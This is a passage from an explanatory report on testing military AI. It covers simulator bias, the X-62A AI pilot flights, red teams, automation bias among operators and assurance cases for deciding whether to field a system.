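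More simulated runs will not help. If b is the simulator's bias, p its success rate and n the number of independent runs, the average squared error of the estimate is

b² + p(1 − p)/n.

Running a simulation more times reduces random error but not bias. Suppose an aid for finding tanks detects 95 per cent of them in simulation but only 75 per cent in reality. An estimate from a million simulated runs will still be about 20 percentage points too high, whereas an estimate from 40 independent live flights would typically be wrong by about seven points.

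Testers can expose the bias with paired runs. They fly a live trial, record the conditions, recreate the same trial in the simulator and run the same version of the software. Forty invented pairs might come out like this:

| | Live: tank found | Live: tank missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated: tank found** | 29 | 9 |
| **Simulated: tank missed** | 1 | 1 |

The simulated and live results differ in ten pairs, and in nine of these the simulator's result is too favourable. If the simulator were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Testers can examine the tanks in those nine pairs, and may notice that most had cold engines. Comparing only the averages is riskier, because a simulator that is wrong equally often in both directions will produce the right average.

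Pairing can reveal the problem even if nobody thought to record engine temperature, as long as some of the real tanks were cold. If the range staff drove every tank into position just before the flight, the live trials would contain the same mistake.

Paired runs also show how far a simulator can reduce the number of live flights needed. To estimate live performance, testers can average a very large number of simulated runs and add the average difference between the paired results (live minus simulated). With the poor simulator above, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about seven points, no better than the 40 live flights alone. If the simulator had disagreed with the live result in only three pairs, two one way and one the other, the standard error would be about four points, which would otherwise take roughly 100 live flights. This assumes that testers chose the 40 flights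 at random from the conditions they simulated. If engineers use those flights to correct the simulator, testers need new flights to validate it.

### Integration testing

A model that passes on a developer's workstation can fail on a drone. The drone's computer is smaller, so engineers compress the model, often by storing its parameters with fewer digits. This slightly changes the model's confidence scores, so a distant tank that scored just above the detection threshold may now score just below it. This loss can be hard to see in the overall result. If one test image in ten shows a distant vehicle, a drop of one percentage point in overall recall could mean a ten-point drop for distant vehicles.

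The delay before the box appears also matters. If the box appears 0.4 seconds late, a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second has moved six metres, about its own length, and the box may sit on whatever was behind the lorry.

A new sensor can cause a larger change. With a camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 10-degree view, a six-metre vehicle seen from the side at two kilometres is about 33 pixels long. If the army switches to a cheaper camera with 1,280 pixels across 20 degrees, the same vehicle is only about 11 pixels long. The model has not changed, but its old test results are weak evidence of how well it will do with a third as many pixels in each direction.

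Integration testers look for such faults by changing one thing at a time. They might first run the same stored images on the workstation and on the drone's computer and compare the outputs. Next they replay video at full speed with the drone's other software running, then connect the real camera on a bench, and finally fly the drone. Engineers call a bench test hardware-in-the-loop when it feeds simulated signals to real hardware. If testers go straight from the workstation to the field and the aid does badly, they won't know whether the cause is the compression, the camera or the weather.

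### The X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme to develop AI pilots for dogfights (close-range air battles).

The AI pilots started in simulation, where one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, and put the software into a real jet, the X-62A, in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had its own project on longer-range combat, counts 12 flights for the two projects that month. The opponents and weapons in these flights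 were simulated. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying how large they were.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a contractor's account of its own work, describes one such difference. Before an AI pilot flew, the company expected it to win more than 90 per cent of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. On early flights, test pilots still found that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. The company reports an immediate improvement.

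The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on encounters in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

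Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI independently. Shield AI lists limits at which the crew would stop an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The flights showed that a team could let learned software fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres, and change that software quickly, with a crew ready to take over. They did not establish how reliable the software was, because it kept changing and the 21 flights were therefore not repeated trials of one system. Even 21 identical trials without a failure would support a claim of only about 87 per cent reliability. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop whether the AI had beaten the human pilot. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that AI "wins routinely"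 in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, but added that this was given how DARPA had structured the test.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, lists other things the X-62A did not yet include in May 2025: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat.

The Air Force has also tested an automatic safety layer on the jet. The software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these results do not show how the layer would handle an AI pilot's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* had applied a similar layer to a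 neural-network controller, but only in simulation.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train AI pilots to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of AI pilots in simplified simulations and varied the conditions at random, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range. This is a sensible defence against a simulator's errors, but it works only for features that someone thought to vary. The best performers moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights that autumn.

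The crew took off manually and started the AI from a tablet, and it then responded to a simulated missile. Once, to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the real jet, and the three the magazine interviewed agreed that it had. The participants did not judge the AI by how many missiles it escaped, since escape was sometimes impossible.

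The Aviationist (2026) reports Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 100 test points and mentions software that compares an AI pilot's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, which is the right comparison. The company calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust", but outsiders would need to see the differences between paired simulated and real flights to judge that.

In April 2026, the X-62A's AI pilot used data from a real sensor, an infrared pod, to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). This partly fills the sensor gap, but 27 is a count of successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts, and interpreting it would require knowing how hard the T-38 tried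 to get away. In a parallel set of trials, mostly about integration, the team installed another supplier's AI pilot on the jet and tested rules to keep the aircraft within limits that its users had set, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

The Air Force has also begun using ordinary F-16s with added equipment. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that check flights started in June 2026 and that an AI pilot took control about a month later while a human monitored it from the cockpit.

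Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot on board. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight on 3 October 2026, according to Comoglio's *Northrop Grumman YFQ-48A Talon Blue First Autonomous Flight* (2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets, are taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

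Without a pilot on board, safety depends more on software, people on the ground and the handover between them. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a case in which experts examined these arrangements for an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller, after the aircraft had been through the required safety reviews. The experts looked for commands that could cause harm if they came too early, too late or not at all, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. Some handover procedures were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might have been unsafe. The team made 49 changes to its flight-test procedures before flying.

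### Testing against an attacker

An enemy will look for an AI system's weak points, so testers use a red team, a group that attacks the system on purpose. Attacks on AI fall into three broad categories: data poisoning, evasion (deceiving the finished model) and extraction. Extraction recovers the model, or information about its training data, from its outputs or from captured equipment. This can make evasion easier, because an enemy with a copy of the vehicle aid can try out camouflage in private.

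The result depends partly on who plays the attacker. Developers know the system best but benefit if it passes. Soldiers who play the enemy know how real units hide their vehicles, while security specialists know more about the software and data. Software can also play the attacker and try far more variations than people can, as the simulated opponents did in the X-62A's first dogfights, but it may exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the field. The guidebook warns more generally that a test's assumptions about the adversary may not match the real threat. The red team's report should state what access it had, because withstanding an attacker who can only watch the drone from the ground is much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding one who has captured it.

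A red team's success rate can understate the threat from an enemy. Suppose the team tries 100 camouflage patterns against the vehicle aid and five work, a success rate of 5 per cent. An enemy who finds out which five work will use only those. Even an enemy who picks patterns blindly, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. A report is more informative if it shows how success rises with the number of tries, the time spent and the level of access. After developers fix a weakness, the red team should attack again with full knowledge of the fix. Repeating only the old attacks would show whether they still work, but little about what an enemy would try next.

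Critics object that red teaming, like all testing, can find faults but can't show that there are none. Defenders reply that it still puts a bound on the effort an attacker needs. This reply is strongest when the red team succeeds. If three people with a captured drone defeat the aid in two weeks, an enemy with the same skills and access needs no more people or time.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If one team fails in 30 days, the attack may be hard, or the team may have missed something that another team would quickly find. If testers could draw ten red teams at random from all teams of a certain kind, and all ten failed in 30 days, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 26 per cent of such teams would succeed in that time. After a single failure, they could say only that no more than 95 per cent would, which is almost no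 assurance. Real enemies may also be more skilled than any team the testers can hire.

Any estimate of the effort needed also goes out of date as attackers get better tools or capture more equipment. The guidebook recommends that red teams keep attacking systems after they enter service.

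## Testing the operator and the machine together

When the aid marks a possible vehicle with a box on the drone operator's screen, the operator may report it or dismiss it, and may also notice a vehicle that the aid missed. Headquarters sees only what the operator reports. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, the record of a session at a 2024 summit in Seoul, warns that an AI that is 95 per cent reliable may therefore serve its users worse than one that is 90 per cent reliable, if they find it harder to make up for its failures. According to the same record, nobody yet has a dependable way to measure this trade-off in a test.

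### How a better model can make a worse team

Some invented rates show how this can happen. Two aids each classify 10,000 objects as military or civilian, and operators review every answer. With the more accurate aid, the operators correct 10 per cent of its errors and overturn 3 per cent of its correct answers. With the less accurate aid, they correct 70 per cent of its errors and overturn 1 per cent of its correct answers.

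| | 95 per cent aid | 90 per cent aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the model | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Correct answers that operators overturn | 285 | 90 |
| Errors from the model | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that operators correct | 50 | 700 |
| Correct answers from the team | 9,265 | 9,610 |

The operators bring the better model down to about 92.7 per cent and raise the worse one to 96.1 per cent. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that operators correct and o the share of its correct answers that they overturn, then

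team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

Operators improve on the model only if (1 − a)c is greater than ao, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that operators correct, and o is the share of its correct answers that they overturn. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, operators must correct 19 per cent of its errors for every 1 per cent of its correct answers that they overturn, or the team will be less accurate than the model alone. Operators who overturn 3 per cent would therefore need to correct 57 per cent of the errors to match the model. At 99 per cent accuracy the ratio is 99 to 1, so human review lowers accuracy more easily as models improve. Lower accuracy is not in itself a reason to remove the operator, because the few errors that operators catch may be the ones that would have killed civilians.

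Operators may correct more of a weaker model's errors because those errors are obvious, such as a box drawn round a barn. A stronger model may fail mainly on images that people also find hard, such as a tank under netting, so even a diligent operator will correct few of its errors. The display and the training also affect how many errors operators correct. David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory told the Seoul session that many systems depend on a human to fix the machine's errors, but testers do not effectively check whether this happens. They also often leave out the possibility that the human will overrule a correct answer.

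### What testers measure, and how the measures mislead

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI lists what testers should evaluate about a human-machine team, from usability to the operator's response to unexpected behaviour. It largely leaves the choice of methods to the testers, and most available methods come from human-factors research on pilots and control-room staff.

Joint accuracy is the share of cases that the team gets right. Testers give operators cases with known answers and score the final reports. They also need to score the same operators without the aid. Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, but an analyst who always deferred to that version would have done worse than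 one who ignored it. Joint accuracy can also hide which errors remain. If the vehicle aid marks a bus as a tank, the operator can check the marked object. If it misses a tank, the operator finds it only by searching the rest of the screen. Testers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

Evaluators take decision time from the system's logs, usually as the interval between a box appearing and the operator responding. A short time may mean that the display is clear or that the operator has stopped checking. Averages also hide the few very slow decisions, which may be the difficult and important ones. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS on a 2021 workshop, argues that speed and precision are often not the measures most relevant to a mission, and that the most important measures tend to be the hardest to quantify.

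The Pentagon's manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, while human-factors specialists usually mean the demand on the operator. They often measure it with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which operators rate six things after a session, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. Testers can also add a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and treat slower responses as a sign that the operator has little attention to spare. Soldiers may not admit to strain on a questionnaire, and the second task adds to the load it measures. The manual also calls for physiological assessments. Pupil size, for example, tends to rise with mental effort, but it also changes with the brightness of the screen. A low workload can also be a bad sign, because an operator who accepts every box has little to do.

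Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of where things are, what they mean and what is likely to happen next. In a simulator, testers can freeze the scene without warning, blank the screen and ask where the nearest friendly unit is or which way a convoy is heading. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The interruptions may lead operators to memorise what they expect to be asked next, and testers can't freeze a live flight. Eye tracking avoids these interruptions, but it records only where operators looked, and people don't always notice what they look at.

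Testers need to measure reliance separately for cases in which the system is right and cases in which it is wrong. The overall rate at which operators agree with the system is a poor measure by itself. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts everything agrees with it 100 per cent of the time, and one who catches every error and never overturns a correct answer agrees 95 per cent of the time. Testers therefore plant errors among the cases. To find out whether the aid changed an operator's mind, they can ask for the operator's answer before showing the aid's, or compare operators who have the aid with others who don't. Asking first gives a direct measure, but it makes operators look carefully and commit to an answer, which they may not do when the aid's answer is on the screen from the start.

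Testers can measure whether operators notice that the system has left its operating envelope by taking it beyond that envelope without telling them. In a simulator, fog might close in or the landscape might change to one the model was not trained on. Testers record whether operators notice, how long they take and what they do next. They also need ordinary flights for comparison, because otherwise an operator who switched off the system at every slight change in conditions would get a perfect score. The surprise works properly only once per operator, and operators who know they are being tested may be expecting it.

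### Experiments on over-reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, and a practice of defaulting to automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of aversion. According to the paper, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under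 extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an enemy's and practised on five images with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more images, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether the recommendation was correct.

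Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. The researchers also combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into an index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it.

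The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes all switches, even those from a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The figure of 16 per cent therefore comes mostly from the shape of the fitted curve. A separate analysis is more direct evidence of whether people used the advice well. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

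In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

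| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were much less likely than the public to switch to wrong advice, but this difference is somewhat less certain than it appears from the simplest test, which treated all trials as independent and gave a p-value below 0.001. A regression that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI, gave a p-value of roughly 0.01. The 95 per cent intervals for the predicted chances of switching are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

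The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets reject correct advice as often as anyone else. They say that the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in these trials. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 trials, almost exactly the number in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the row would be weak evidence about aversion. This problem affects the comparison for wrong advice less. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer is right, and the cadets, who were probably right more often, still switched to wrong answers less.

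Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't separate these from other differences. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and they were much better at the task. The public's average practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing". The regression adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but a stronger test would randomly assign only some cadets to training.

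Operators' training and the way a system is described to them may matter more to testers than operators' general attitudes to AI. Cadets and the public gave almost the same average answers on a scale of trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, and these scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for testing operators with planted errors. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had completed its testing and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with how often the advice was right. In an operational test, operators should hear the same description of the system that fielded units will hear, or their reliance on it may differ from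 that of those units.

These experiments probably understate the risk from an accurate aid. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Participants also had to give a first answer before seeing any advice, and the design could not detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice a tank because no box appeared. The percentages are useful for planning a test, but testers can't assume they apply to the vehicle aid.

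### Thousands of images, tens of operators

A laboratory can run a model on 10,000 images overnight, but most operator tests have tens of participants available at best, according to the record of the Seoul session. If 20 operators review 100 images each and the aid is 95 per cent accurate, they see only 100 errors between them, or about five each. Each operator's results are correlated with one another, because a careful operator tends to catch more errors than a careless one. If that correlation is 0.2, the design effect, which earlier reduced 1,000 images to 39, is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The 100 errors then carry as much information as about 56 independent ones.

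Testers can choose harder cases, so that the aid errs on 40 of each operator's 100 images. Across 20 operators this gives 800 errors, but the design effect rises to 8.8, so they are equivalent to only about 91 independent errors. With the same correlation, 20 operators can never provide the equivalent of more than 100, however many images each one sees. Adding images therefore soon does little to improve precision, and testers who want a more precise result need more operators.

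Selecting hard cases also changes how operators behave. If they see an aid fail 40 times in 100, they will start to check it, and testers will overestimate how many errors operators would catch in service. Testers can check for this by giving groups of operators different shares of errors and seeing whether operators catch a smaller proportion when errors are rarer. At the extreme, each operator sees a long run of correct answers followed by one serious error. This is closer to real use, but 20 operators then provide only 20 observations. If ten of them miss the error, the true share of operators who would miss it could plausibly be between 27 and 73 per cent.

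The raw score on a set of selected cases doesn't measure the team's accuracy in service, but testers can partly correct for this with the formula above, using the model's accuracy from the large laboratory test and the two operator rates from the small one. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate, misjudging the correction rate by ten percentage points shifts the estimated team accuracy by only half a point, while misjudging the overturn rate by one point shifts it by almost a full point. Operators therefore also need to review many images that the aid gets right. The method assumes that operators would treat the aid's everyday errors as they treat the selected ones.

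A within-subject design, in which each operator works both with and without the aid, gives a more precise estimate from a small group. Suppose operators' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the correlation between their two scores is 0.7. With 20 operators, the estimated benefit of the aid has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Separate groups with and without the aid would need about 67 operators each to match that. Half the operators should start with the aid and half without, on different but equally hard images, so that practice and fatigue don't favour either condition. Even then, people who have grown used to the boxes may search less well without them, which would make the aid look more useful than it is.

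Simulated operators could in principle supply thousands of cases. In 2021 ARLIS recommended modelling users in simulation, but three years later the Seoul session's record still describes effective modelling as desirable and not achievable "in any validated manner". If someone sets simulated operators to correct 70 per cent of errors, the simulation can't show that real operators would do the same. Simple models can still help in planning. If 12 boxes appear every minute and each takes six seconds to check, the operator has 72 seconds of work per minute, so planners know without an experiment that some boxes will go unchecked. To support a claim about performance, an operator model would need paired comparisons with real people, like those for a flight simulator. A match with rested volunteers would not show that the model also fits tired soldiers.

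ARLIS also suggests using field exercises and collecting data unobtrusively from systems in service. These methods cover many more operators, in realistic conditions. They may also be the only practical source of data on systems such as AI agents, whose supervisors may judge one long task, whereas an image analyst judges hundreds of boxes. However, the logs record that an operator overruled the system, but often nobody knows whether the operator was right.

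Participants in the Seoul session heard that operator tests usually come late in development, when changes are hard to make. Small early tests can reveal serious problems with the display, though they can't measure team accuracy. If a fault would affect a third of operators, a trial with five has an 87 per cent chance of revealing it.

### The Minab school strike

Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The opening attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software from Palantir.

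Press reports give several causes for the Minab school strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report about an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the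 military's systems did not share information.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible, not AI. Satellite images showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, Semafor reports, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target unless they compared current images with older ones. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed, if at all.

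A test could examine the over-reliance that the reports describe. Targeting staff would work through a simulated list at wartime speed. A few entries would contain planted faults, such as a military building that had since become a school, and more recent images showing the change would be available to anyone who looked. Some teams would receive the entries as AI recommendations, and others would receive the same entries without AI. If the teams with AI approved the school more often, that would be evidence of over-reliance. If both groups approved it equally often, the old data and the pace of work would be likelier causes.

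Testers should also vary the time available and whether the software shows an alert. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target, so a test without time pressure could miss the problem. The test would need whole teams, including the officers who set the pace, because measuring one analyst's automation bias will not reveal a commander's decision to skip the checks. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this through experiments with teams.

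Such a test could show whether a particular unit, with particular software and rules, tends to miss outdated intelligence, though it would not establish what happened in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Those checks would also provide a record of which decisions were right, which the logs of a system in service usually lack.

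## Turning test results into a justified decision to field

By the end of testing, the officer who decides whether to field the vehicle aid may have results from stored images, simulations, live flights and sessions with operators. The officer has to judge from these results how the aid will perform in a war. An assurance case is a written structure that links the test results to that judgment. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument for why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in service.

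Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice of making assurance cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Those about safety are still called safety cases, and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need one before approval. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed for the Pentagon that every AI system should have a case showing that, within its defined scope, it will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service.

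### A small case for the vehicle aid

The top claim for the vehicle aid might be that, when used within its operating envelope, it helps a reconnaissance platoon find enemy vehicles without unacceptable risk to troops or civilians. Three sub-claims support this claim. The results are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why it should hold in service |
|---|---|---|
| The aid marks at least 85 per cent of military vehicles. | It marked the vehicle on 111 of 120 live flights. | Testers flew the production drone and picked the flights at random from the envelope. |
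| Operators do better with the aid than without it. | Twenty operators, each tested both ways, found 8 percentage points more military vehicles with the aid and reported no more civilian ones. | They were ordinary soldiers working at wartime speed, and the aid made errors at a realistic rate. |
| The boxes disappear when the drone leaves the envelope. | They disappeared in all 60 trials. | The trials covered the limits on range, light and weather. |

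All the flights took place between April and October, so nobody knows how the aid performs over snow. The case therefore excludes snow-covered ground from the envelope.

A reader can test this structure by looking for a situation in which all three sub-claims are true and the top claim is false. For example, headquarters might trust a report more once it knows that an AI system marked the vehicle, and drop its own second check. More civilian lorries would then come under fire even though the operators had made no more mistakes than before. Closing this gap requires either a fourth sub-claim about headquarters or a narrower top claim.

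The third sub-claim has two weaknesses. Sixty trials without a failure support 95 per cent reliability overall, but if testers divided them equally among the three limits, the 20 trials of each limit support only about 86 per cent. The software also has no limit for snow, so the boxes will stay on the screen in January unless the operator remembers the rule.

Even a complete set of sub-claims leaves some doubt. If each of the three has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 86 per cent if they are independent, and between 85 and 95 per cent if they are not. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a whole case. Graydon and Holloway, who examined such proposals for NASA, knew of little evidence that working safety engineers would get trustworthy results from any of them. It seems better to show the officer the weakest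 sub-claim than a single percentage for the whole case.

### How sound data can support a false conclusion

Richard and colleagues are most concerned about cases in which the claims and the evidence are both in order but nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claims. Test evidence depends on the version of the system tested, the test conditions, the points sampled and the measures used. It supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches real use.

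The count of 111 in 120 could be accurate and still mislead in four ways. The developer may have compressed the model after the eightieth flight. Every tank may have had a hot engine. The drone may have been unable to fly in rain that month, so that the randomly selected flights covered only dry days. And testers may have counted a detection whenever a box appeared, even if it came too late for the operator to report the tank.

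More flights of the same kind would make the case look stronger without strengthening it. The link is even weaker for AI agents, which choose some of their own inputs and tools after testing ends.

### The charge of confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and the format requires them to give reasons why it should. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that they therefore look for evidence that fits a conclusion they have already reached, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

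The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, because it had created a culture of "paper safety". But Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases are about managing risk, not assuming safety, so he seems to be criticising how people had used the method more than the method itself.

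Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism but reject another common one, that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development. Some critics would prefer detailed standards that prescribe what each kind of system must pass. A fixed list leaves less room for persuasion, and it may well be the better choice for a familiar product such as a radio. The drawback for a learned model is that whoever writes the list has to know in advance that mud or a cold engine might matter.

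### Writing down the doubts

The main remedy is to make authors record the reasons they might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would invalidate a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind.

A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence or the step between them. "The aid misses tanks with cold engines" attacks the first sub-claim. "The range staff logged three misses as aborted flights" attacks the evidence, and "the flights were all in summer" attacks the inference from the test flights to use in the field. The people making the case then have to answer each doubt with more evidence, change the system, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt in the case as a risk that someone must accept.

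Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says authors should search systematically for defeaters and record the results in the case, much as safety engineers keep a hazard log. It also describes a counter-case, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the vehicle aid, someone would have to argue as well as they could that the platoon is better off without it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, includes typical challenges in the template so that authors consider them from the start.

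Independent reviewers are a good defence against bias, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They may also struggle to follow the case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who must first extract the argument from the documents, and authors who assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. Gohar and colleagues propose recording each doubt on a standard card to make this easier. The card lists who raised the doubt and their expertise, the system version it concerns, the risk that remains after any fix, and what should reopen the question. They derived the card from 46 papers and tried it on two examples, but have not yet studied how well it works for users.

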